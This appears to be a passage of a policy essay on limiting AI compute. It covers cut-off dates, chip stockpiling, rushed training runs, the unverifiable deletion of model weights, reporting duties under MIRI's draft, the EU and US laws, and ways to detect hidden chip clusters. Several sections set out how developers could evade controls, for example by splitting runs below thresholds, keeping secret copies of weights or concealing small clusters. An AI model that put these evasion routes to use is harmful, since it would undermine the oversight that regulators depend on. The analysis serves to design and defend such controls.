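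Early purchases weakened the controls to some extent, but judging whether the controls failed would require knowing how many advanced chips China would have had without them. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, an export model that the United States had restricted 14 months earlier. In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which is consistent with stockpiling, although smuggling could also explain it. Because a chipmaking machine can produce for many years while a stock of memory runs out, a government that expects a rush of purchases should stop sales of the machines first.

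A worldwide restriction on chips would probably cause a smaller rush than the gun ban did. Gun factories could double their output within months, but the few plants that make AI chips and their memory cannot. Early buyers would mainly get chips that others would have bought, so more of the exempt stock would end up with people who wanted to avoid the rule. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may stockpile chips before a global ban to keep unmonitored capacity.

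Even if nobody hurries, the exempt stock would grow by about 10% for each month of delay, as long as the number of working chips keeps tripling every year. Data centres may show how strongly companies react. Live Trading News reports that Rich Privorotsky, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, thinks some companies could bring spending forward into 2027 to start projects before new rules apply. This is a guess, and nobody has yet measured such a shift.

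### Hurrying a training run

A developer who already has a large cluster can train a model without waiting for deliveries. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations a day, so they pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two and a half days. With two weeks' notice of the cut-off, the developer could complete a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with a month's notice, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

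A developer can copy a model trained before the cut-off date onto as many machines as are available, which isn't possible with a chip bought early or an extra gun made in 1994. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If the model can do AI research, even a single training run finished before the cut-off date could weaken the threshold, because the model could help find better training methods that people could then use in runs below the legal limit.

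### Why deletion is hard to verify

A government could try to undo a hurried training run by ordering the developer to delete the model. Barnett argues that other countries could not confirm that the developer had complied. A model is a set of files, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes around 13 minutes.

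Training produces many copies of the weights because developers run parts or instances of the model on many chips at once and save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) so they can restart after a failure. An inspector can watch someone erase a particular drive but cannot confirm that no other drive holds the same files. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power consumption. The developer has better access to the hardware than any outside thief and may have the strongest reason to keep a copy. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

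An order to delete a model can still be worthwhile. It would end public access to the model, and employees might report a company that kept a secret copy. But it would not reassure a rival government enough for both sides to stop monitoring. Barnett therefore thinks the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model should at least trigger monitoring of what its developer runs, along with surveillance to guard against theft of the weights. These measures could still come too late if someone had already taken a copy.

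The American superintelligence bill faces the same difficulty. According to Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence under the bill. The agency could destroy the copies it knew about, but it would have trouble confirming, or proving to others, that no more existed.

Publishing the weights makes control harder still. If only one company has a model, the authorities can order it to stop running the model. If the company has shared the weights with a few partners, the authorities may still be able to stop the spread, though Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the authorities have nobody they could usefully order to stop. A one-terabyte model would just fit into the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s, the largest cluster that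 MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, and users could both run and modify it there.

An open release before the cut-off date creates an exemption that no later law can effectively withdraw. This matters little if the model is harmless, and Barnett would let people keep running today's models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term broadly, to include models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor or could be modified to do so. Regulators would need to apply this test to the models that exist on the cut-off date, which may be much more capable than those that existed when the rule was drafted.

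### Three rules for existing models

| Rule | What counts as existing | Use after the date | Further training | What developers have a reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A model trained before the agreement | Permitted | Up to 10²³ FLOP | Training |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Permitted, with full compliance due by 2 August 2027 | No ban | Launch in the EU |
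| US superintelligence bill, as reported | A system at or above 10²⁵ operations, with different treatment for unreleased ones | Released systems apparently remain available | None during the pause | Launch |

MIRI's draft lets people keep the benefits of existing models while preventing large improvements. It limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model and 0.02% of that used for a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. A developer could still correct errors or teach the model a narrow task. But the draft would give developers a strong reason to complete a very large run just before the agreement, since they could use the resulting model indefinitely.

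The European Union exempted older models only temporarily. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including some that involve notification, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left the 2027 deadline unchanged. The amendments adopted in 2026 went through further negotiation, so the deadline is best confirmed in the consolidated text.

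The two extra years do not seem to have caused an obvious rush to release models before the cut-off date. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after it. One launch is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because the exemption only delayed documentation and safety duties. A company would gain much more from finishing a model early if a prohibition followed. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of older models also need not retrain them where that is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome. This exception is sensible for a documentation rule but would be risky for a rule meant to contain dangerous models.

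The American bill would be far stricter. According to The Standard, the House version, H.R. 10538, covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Counting both prevents developers from avoiding the restrictions by switching to integer arithmetic. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules.

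One side effect of this treatment is that a developer with a finished but unreleased model would have a strong reason to launch it before the law took effect, even if safety testing was incomplete. A better rule would let the developer release a model that existed on the cut-off date later, if it passed the tests. The developer would then have no reason to skip the tests, although it might still hurry the training.

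The freeze on modification could also prevent repairs. Developers fine-tune models to stop users from using prompts to bypass their safeguards, and a literal ban would apply to that work. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order changes to a dangerous system, but the pause would begin before the department was fully staffed. Unless H.R. 10538 already allows urgent repairs, Congress should add an exception, perhaps with a compute limit like MIRI's.

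The Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. If the Secretary lowered it, models that had been outside the pause could become subject to the pause without any new training. The bill would need to specify whether their owners could still modify them.

### Choosing the cut-off date

The most direct way to prevent a rush is to set the cut-off date no later than the announcement. New Zealand did this after the Christchurch mosque shootings of 15 March 2019. On 21 March the government announced a ban on most semi-automatic firearms. The same afternoon, it used an existing law to reclassify them, which stopped most people from buying them. Parliament passed the full ban about three weeks later. Canada announced a freeze on handgun sales in May 2022, but the regulation took effect only in October, and many people bought handguns in the meantime.

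New Zealand's approach depended on a government that already had the legal power to act and a parliament that agreed almost unanimously. Neither condition holds for AI in the United States. The first joint declaration by the United States and China in MIRI's outline of an international agreement could name the cut-off date long before the two governments had negotiated the limits. The date would discourage hurried purchases only if buyers believed an agreement would follow.

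An interim freeze suspends an activity while officials or legislators decide on a permanent rule. Live Trading News, in an article hostile to such measures, reports that Texas has had a freeze on environmental permits and grid connections for data centres since August 2026, while the state audits them. A freeze on training would cost less than halting a construction site, because developers could resume from their last checkpoint and use the chips for inference in the meantime.

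The last checkpoint can be a capable model, though. A developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would already have a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the freeze should specify whether the developer may use it. The freeze should also expire after a fixed period, such as six months, unless legislators adopt the permanent rule. Otherwise an official could turn a temporary suspension into a lasting ban without a vote.

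Another option is to limit stocks. When ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, the EU required them to pay for farm products they had accumulated beyond normal levels. Estonia had to pay about €45 million for more than 90,000 tonnes of surplus sugar. A chip authority could similarly exempt only what an owner would normally have bought. But sugar consumption is stable, while global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a company bought 10,000 chips one year and 33,000 the next, the authority could not easily tell whether it was hoarding or keeping pace with the market.

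A limit on who may buy chips is easier to apply. Barnett suggests restricting direct purchases by small buyers and offering them remote access through cloud companies instead. Early purchases would then mostly go to large data centres that authorities can find, though remote users would also need supervision. Such limits do not address models, because a developer needs only one copy of a model.

A short notice period is the simplest remedy and gives honest owners some time to comply. It can work well against chip purchases if the exemption depends on the delivery date rather than the order date, because suppliers need months to fill large orders. The four weeks' notice before the memory controls took effect was more generous than it looks, since suppliers could ship goods they had already made. Notice works badly against training on chips already installed. In two weeks, the owner of 100,000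 H100s could exceed the American bill's threshold six times over.

The rules for chips and training runs therefore need to start on different dates. The exemption could cover chips delivered by the day the government publishes the full legal text, and the duties themselves could start later. Very large training runs should stop on the day of publication, under an interim freeze if the permanent ban is not ready. Developers could give the authority a cryptographic hash of their models' weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The hash would later prove that a model had existed by that date without revealing the weights.

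### Objections to retroactive dates

The US Constitution prohibits ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were lawful when they committed them. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to criminal punishment since *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Congress therefore could not imprison someone for a training run completed before a ban became law, even if the bill named an earlier cut-off date. The superintelligence bill's penalties include prison, so this limit would apply to them.

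Congress could more safely use the earlier date to decide who qualifies for an exemption. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that banned the possession of alcohol, including alcohol the owner had bought legally before the law. By the same reasoning, Congress could ban future use of a model that was rushed through training before the law took effect, without punishing anyone for having trained it. The model's owner might still demand compensation.

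Civil laws can reach further back if Congress clearly says so. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a December 1987 tax change that Congress applied from October 1986. The justices gave weight to Congress's prompt action and to the retroactive period being only slightly longer than a year. A cut-off date a few months before an AI law would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving, while one several years earlier would be much more vulnerable. European courts also allow some retroactive economic rules, but only if the purpose requires it and the law respects people's legitimate expectations.

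The fairness objection is that people cannot plan around rules that do not exist yet. For example, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced the superintelligence bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September 2026, 20 days before Sanders introduced it in the Senate. The announcement promised a pause on advanced AI development but gave no figure in FLOP, so a developer could not have known from it whether a planned run of 10²⁵ operations would be affected.

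The definition of superintelligence also varied between documents. The sponsors' one-page summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while the press release on the bill's introduction, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that "exceeds" it across most domains. A cut-off date should therefore be no earlier than the publication of a text containing the threshold and definitions.

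Even a published bill is weak notice, because most bills never become law. According to Live Trading News, neither version of this bill had received a hearing by early November. If Congress passed a similar bill in 2028 with a cut-off date of September 2026, it would penalise companies for ignoring a proposal that was unlikely to pass at the time. Companies that stopped training whenever a senator introduced a bill would fall behind those that did not. A cut-off date is easier to defend if it is the day a committee or chamber approves the bill, although developers would then have more time to rush purchases and training runs.

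An early cut-off date also favours whoever already has the most chips. A newcomer whose servers arrive a week late might get no exemption, while an established competitor gets one for a hundred times as many servers. The Montreal Protocol made some allowance for plants already under contract. A chip rule could likewise exempt orders paid for before the date, with a cap per buyer so that a large company could not use the exemption to protect a stockpile.

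## Requiring notice and registration

An exemption for chips delivered before a cut-off date works only if the authority knows when they arrived and who had them. Owners can provide that information through notices and registers, which cost them much less than a prohibition would and can start years before one.

### Notification, registration and licensing

Suppose a university owns 64 H100 chips and wants to train a model on them in May. Under a notification duty, it tells the authority in April how large the run will be and can start in May whether or not anyone replies. Under a registration duty, it enters the chips in an official list with their address and serial numbers, and updates the entry whenever it buys or sells some. The authority then knows what the university has, but not that a run is about to begin. Under a licensing duty, the university applies in April and has to wait for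 permission, even if the answer comes in August.

A rule is easiest to classify by whether the activity may go ahead if the authority never answers. If it may, the rule is a notification duty, and otherwise it is a licence. The official name can mislead. In July 2025 Malaysia told exporters of American AI chips to give at least 30 days' notice if they knew or suspected that someone might misuse the chips, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). But the authority then decides whether to approve the shipment, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* explains. The World Trade Organization's database of trade restrictions accordingly classes the measure as licensing, in the entry *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

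The US chip rule of November 2026 applies two of these duties to the same goods. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. If the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, exporters only have to report the shipment by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A report on chips shipped on 2 March could arrive on 1 April, which is too late to stop the shipment but early enough for counting chips.

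### How a register prepares for a prohibition

A register provides the chip count needed for any later limit, and it shows which owners must comply and which chips qualify for an exemption. Arms control treaties have used declarations in this way. Scher and colleagues note that parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided inventories of their large warships, and that the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons.

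In Malaysia, a licensing duty has come before a register. The US rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Yet Malaysia's trade ministry does not have details of data centre operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A disclosure law is in preparation, and the government expects to introduce its data centre bill in 2027, probably too late to help with the February deadline.

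How owners expect a register to be used affects how honestly they complete it. They gain by overstating what they have if the register will determine future allowances, and by hiding it if they expect confiscation. Connecticut required owners of assault weapons to register them by January 2014. They registered about 50,000, although a firearms trade association had estimated that the state contained around 350,000. That estimate may have been far too high, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many owners did not register. Sales records would make it riskier for owners to hide chips, but a chip register should also reward honesty by exempting only registered chips and stating in advance how long the exemption will last.

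A notification duty can become a licensing requirement over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting with notice of the largest training runs. Regulators could later require a risk assessment, in which the developer argues that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually their own approval, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. That expectation was reasonable for the threshold he had in mind, 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for much lower ones.

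### The three reports in MIRI's draft

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, member countries file all three reports with the technical body.

| | Register of clusters | Chip transfer | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad | A run above 10²² FLOP |
| When it is due | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | 14 days before the transfer | Before the run starts |
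| What it contains | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips | The planned transfer, plus route and custody if it crosses a border | All code and data, and an estimate of total FLOP |
| Who sees it | The technical body | The technical body, whose inspectors may watch the transfer | The technical body and inspectors for the United States and China |
| If nobody answers | The register stands | The chips stay where they are | The run cannot start |

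Only the first is a registration duty, and the other two are licences. The register also depends on the transfer reports. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase by about a third in 90 days, so a country that copied the register without these reports would often be working with old figures.

Because the duties fall on countries, each country needs a domestic law that makes owners report before its own deadline. If owners had 60 of the 120 days to declare their clusters, officials would have the other 60 to compare the declarations with sales records.

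The articles on training and chip transfers set no deadline for the inspectors' decision, so a developer could submit everything and wait indefinitely. American rules for chip designers offer one way to limit such delays. Since April 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a designer that has applied for approved status can count as "authorized" for 180 days after applying, on conditions that include quarterly reporting, which gives the authority information while it decides. For training runs, provisional permission would defeat the purpose of requiring approval, so a better rule would oblige inspectors to approve or refuse within, for example, 30 days and to give reasons for a refusal.

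Errors could have severe consequences because the draft assumes that AI development exceeding the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. A country that discovers an unreported run must report and stop it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. If a student expects to use 9 × 10²¹ FLOP but mistakenly uses 1.1 × 10²², the articles on definitions and training do not distinguish this from deliberate concealment. A corrected report within a few days should be enough for a small overrun, with harsher treatment for repeated ones.

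The approval procedure is also expensive for small runs. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, as the institute estimates, one of 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000. Bringing an American and a Chinese inspector to the site could easily cost more than the training. Notification alone would be enough between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, if inspectors could still require approval for any run that used unfamiliar methods. However, they would lose the chance to stop some small but clever experiments.

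### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

Existing AI laws demand much less information and apply at much higher thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | US reporting under the 2023 executive order | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers and owners of large clusters | Large frontier developers |
| What triggers it | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | A model above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | A model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
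| When it is due | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months (as proposed in 2024) | On registration, then every two years |
| What it contains | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Training plans, security, test results, and the location and size of clusters | The company's identity, owners and contacts |
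| Who sees it | The European Commission, which must publish a list of the models | The Commerce Department | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Dropped | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |

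Under the European duty, a provider may continue training after it notifies the Commission, so the duty causes no delay. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. A provider can argue that its model does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to indicate, but it must still file the notice.

The American duty began with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Establishing a baseline takes several years of comparable reports, so a legislature should create the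 duty by statute, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

New York requires companies to register but does not ask them to list their chips or training runs. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Officials will be able to use the register to find out whom to contact after an accident, but not to work out how much training a limit would prohibit.

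In early 2026 the US government considered conditions for chip exports that depended on the size of the installation. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report based on a draft document, gives these tiers:

| Number of chips | Conditions in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a cluster |
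| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centres or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the tiers differently. In its version, shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get faster approval. Medium-sized projects would need clearance before applying for a licence, and would have to disclose how they used their infrastructure and admit inspectors. Only the largest projects would need assurances between governments. The accounts are hard to reconcile because the department never published an official text. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip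 exports*.

These tiers were therefore never law. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reports that they would have been licensing conditions, with officials reviewing exports case by case. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, thought the plan could help stop chips from being diverted to China but that its worldwide scope was too broad. Asking more of larger sites is still a useful idea for a register. The owner of 64 chips could file one page a year, and the owner of 100,000 could report every month.

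The rule that the department did issue in November depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may require a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. A buyer who has been warned could not plausibly claim ignorance. The rule's threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing its chips between buildings, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is in force, although the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

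### Chemical weapons and drug ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines regular declarations with advance notice of the most dangerous shipments. New members have 30 days to submit their first declarations. Each year, all members report the previous year's relevant activities by the end of March and announce the next year's plans 60 to 90 days before that year begins. The amount that triggers a declaration depends on the chemical, and ranges from one kilogram to one tonne a year for chemicals on the Convention's second list. A plant must report if it passed that amount in any of the past three years or expects to next year, so it cannot leave the system by producing less for one year. A chip register could use a similar rule to keep track of owners who temporarily drop below 16 H100s.

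Both the sending and the receiving country must normally notify the Convention's secretariat at least 30 days before transferring a chemical on the first list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The secretariat does not have to approve the transfer, but it can compare the two notices, and a missing one is a warning. MIRI's draft gives the technical body 15 days and requires it to reach a decision. Notice from both sides might be enough for transfers between two monitored data centres.

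Declarations can be wrong for years without inspectors noticing. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors worked from that list. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities declared mustard agent and munitions that it had left out.

Governments also use advance notices to stop shipments of chemicals that traffickers turn into drugs. Under the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, an importing country can ask to be told about such shipments before they leave. Since 2006 the International Narcotics Control Board has run an online system for these notices. The exporting country enters the chemical, the quantity and the companies involved, and officials in the importing country check whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs that much. If they object, the exporting country can stop the shipment. Under EU law, the importing country has 15 working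 days to reply, after which the exporting authority may allow the shipment.

In the first half of 2007, governments taking part in Operation Crystal Flow identified about 35 suspicious shipments and prevented the diversion of more than 50 tonnes of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. A notice can therefore be effective without a general licensing system, provided someone reads it before the goods leave. These figures don't show what share of the illegal trade the governments caught, and traffickers later used other chemicals.

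The same check would work for chips. With cooling and other equipment, 1,000 H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, so officials could ask the local electricity company whether the buyer has a large enough connection. The check would fail if the importing government wanted to hide the chips, so the exporting country needs the power to refuse a shipment even if the importing country raises no objection.

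### A sample notice

This notice is for an invented run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It assumes a duty to notify the authority 30 days in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield Language Ltd, with the name and telephone number of the person who can stop the run |
| Filed on | 3 March 2029 |
| Planned start and end | 2 April to 25 April 2029 |
| Hardware | 512 H100s at one site, register number 0417, serial numbers already on file |
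| Purpose | A model that translates between 40 languages |
| Planned model | 20 billion weights, trained on 3.75 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Pretraining compute | 6 × 20 billion × 3.75 trillion = 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Post-training compute | 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Earlier training | None for this model, and two separate test models of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each |
| Ceiling | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, at which the run stops unless the developer has amended the notice |
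| Code and data | Available for reading at the site, with a hash of each file attached |
| Security | Eleven named people can copy the weights |
| After training | Customers can use the model online, but the company will not publish the weights |

An official can use the notice to check the compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens by six, a common approximation of the operations needed for training. The second is to calculate how long the hardware would take. At half their rated speed, 512 H100s perform about 2.2 × 10²² 16-bit operations a day, so they need 23 days for the run, which matches the planned dates. If the company had reserved the cluster for 60 days, the official would ask how it planned to use the other 37.

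The company may start on 2 April even if nobody has answered. MIRI's draft would require it to wait for both inspectors' approval. The EU AI Act would not require it to notify anyone, because the run uses only 5% of the compute that triggers that duty.

### How reporting fails

A developer may file late because it underestimates a run's compute. The European Union allows two weeks for notice, long enough for 100,000 H100s at half speed to go from the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁵. To prevent such delays, the law starts the two weeks when the provider learns that the model will meet the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should also estimate the compute before a large pretraining run, and their estimates may be off by up to 30%. A run estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore use 1.04 × 10²⁵. A rule that has to stop runs before they pass a limit should require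 notice starting at about half the limit.

Developers can also avoid reporting a training run by dividing it into parts that each fall below the threshold. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers could avoid a report in the same way. The law therefore requires banks to add up a customer's transactions from the same day, and it makes splitting a payment to avoid the report a crime. Counting all the training behind a model toward the threshold would close the same gap for developers.

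That becomes harder when several companies work on the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, roughly doubling the total, without any of them having to notify the Commission. A restriction on training should count the total compute used by all the companies that trained the model.

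Some declarations are incomplete because the filer lacks the information. A Malaysian company may rent out space and electricity without knowing who uses its tenants' chips. Most operators had also promised their clients confidentiality, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star, according to The Straits Times. The building's owner, the chips' owner and the company that rents the computing power should therefore each report what they know, and the law should override confidentiality clauses for this purpose.

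Malaysia's planned register would leave gaps for another reason. The plan follows renewed suspicion, described in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), that companies were using the country to evade US restrictions. The register would cover electricity use and the number of imported chips, but the trade minister says it will include only chips subject to US export controls. That may satisfy the US government, but a cluster of Chinese chips can also train a model, so an authority preparing a general limit on training would have to count those chips too.

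A collection of detailed reports is also a target for spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into an American government system that held security plans and surveys from plants with dangerous chemicals. The agency responsible for the system found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but warned the plants that they might have been accessed. A leak of training code could weaken an AI restriction directly. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a rival that obtains code a year ahead of its own can get the same result with a third of the compute, possibly below the reporting threshold.

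MIRI's draft reduces this danger by requiring logs of access to the data and prohibiting inspectors from taking data or storage devices away. Inspectors could still remember an idea, and one of them would work for a rival government. An authority that collects only hashes and reads the code on site would expose less if it were hacked. For most small runs, it could manage without the code.

Finally, officials may not read what they receive. American banks file more than 20 million reports on large cash transactions a year. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5% of those filed over the previous decade. Unread reports may still discourage some crime, and investigators can look them up years later, but a notice of a dangerous training run serves its purpose only if officials read it in time to stop the run.

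The reporting threshold should depend partly on the number of inspectors. If 20 inspectors each work 200 days a year, they can spend two days on each of 2,000 notices, but less than two hours on each of 20,000. Software could do the simplest checks first, such as whether two developers had claimed the same chips for the same week, and inspectors could start with the notices where the figures disagreed.

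## Detecting evasion and relocation

An authority needs evidence that does not depend on the people it regulates, because someone who intends to break a limit is unlikely to file an honest notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: keeping chips in monitored sites from doing prohibited work, following new chips from the factory to those sites, and finding chips that owners have hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small clusters are the hardest to find and will matter more as training methods improve.

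### Sales records

The authority can begin its search by calculating how many chips are missing, before it knows where they are. Suppose factories have sold 5 million chips, owners have registered 4.9 million, and inspectors have watched the destruction of 50,000. The remaining 50,000 are unaccounted for and could fill five clusters of 10,000.

Real records have larger gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips is therefore a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster, which is still worryingly large.

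Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had located sites holding just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are even harder to find because, as Barnett points out, they may have no formal sales or shipping records.

### Satellite images and electricity use

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best sign from outside a building that chips are running inside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes.

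| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container, with units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings |

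Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. This single test does not establish the smallest site that an intelligence service could find, and none of the owners were trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

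Electricity records can help inspectors choose which buildings to visit, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. However, so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. A 0.1-megawatt cluster would be one of millions of commercial customers with similar demand. Ansari (2026), in *HARDWARE-LEVEL GOVERNANCE OF AI COMPUTE*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

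### Inspections and informants

Inspectors inside a site can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. However, they cannot inspect buildings they do not know about. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha in Iraq while Iraqi scientists pursued a weapons programme in other buildings on the same site.

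A right to visit undeclared places at short notice would help only if governments were willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to request such an inspection since 1997, and none has. Requesting one means accusing another government, which is a serious diplomatic step and an embarrassing one if the inspectors find nothing. Routine visits to randomly chosen buildings would not require an accusation.

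Employees can provide information that satellites cannot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and a chip authority could offer similar rewards. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Regular interviews with those researchers might reveal such a project. However, small sites have few employees who could report them, and an informant in an authoritarian country may risk prison or worse.

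### Monitoring what the chips do

Ansari, a computer scientist, rates 20 ways of governing hardware by how close they are to use. The closest to use is examining the records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as chip type and hours used by each customer. At half its rated speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 takes about 562,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider could warn the authority when a customer reached half that total. The provider would not see work done on the customer's own chips or on chips rented elsewhere, so the authority would have to add up reports from several companies.

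Software can also guess from power use, network traffic and chip activity whether a cluster is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate. If such a classifier were right 95% of the time about both training and other work, and examined 10,000 jobs of which 100 were training, it would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 other jobs. Inspectors would spend most of their time on false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on deliberately disguised training.

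Meters built into chips would be more direct. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could falsify them. No one has a working prototype of a secure meter, and an estimate that Ansari cites implies it would take five and a half to eight years for enough chips to have them. He suggests designing the meters to make tampering obvious afterwards, as seals on nuclear material do, because making it impossible is unrealistic.

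A chip's distance from a known server can be limited by timing its replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. The software could show that a chip had left Malaysia, for example, but not whether a chip still there was working for a customer in another country.

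### CFC-11 and the evidence in the air

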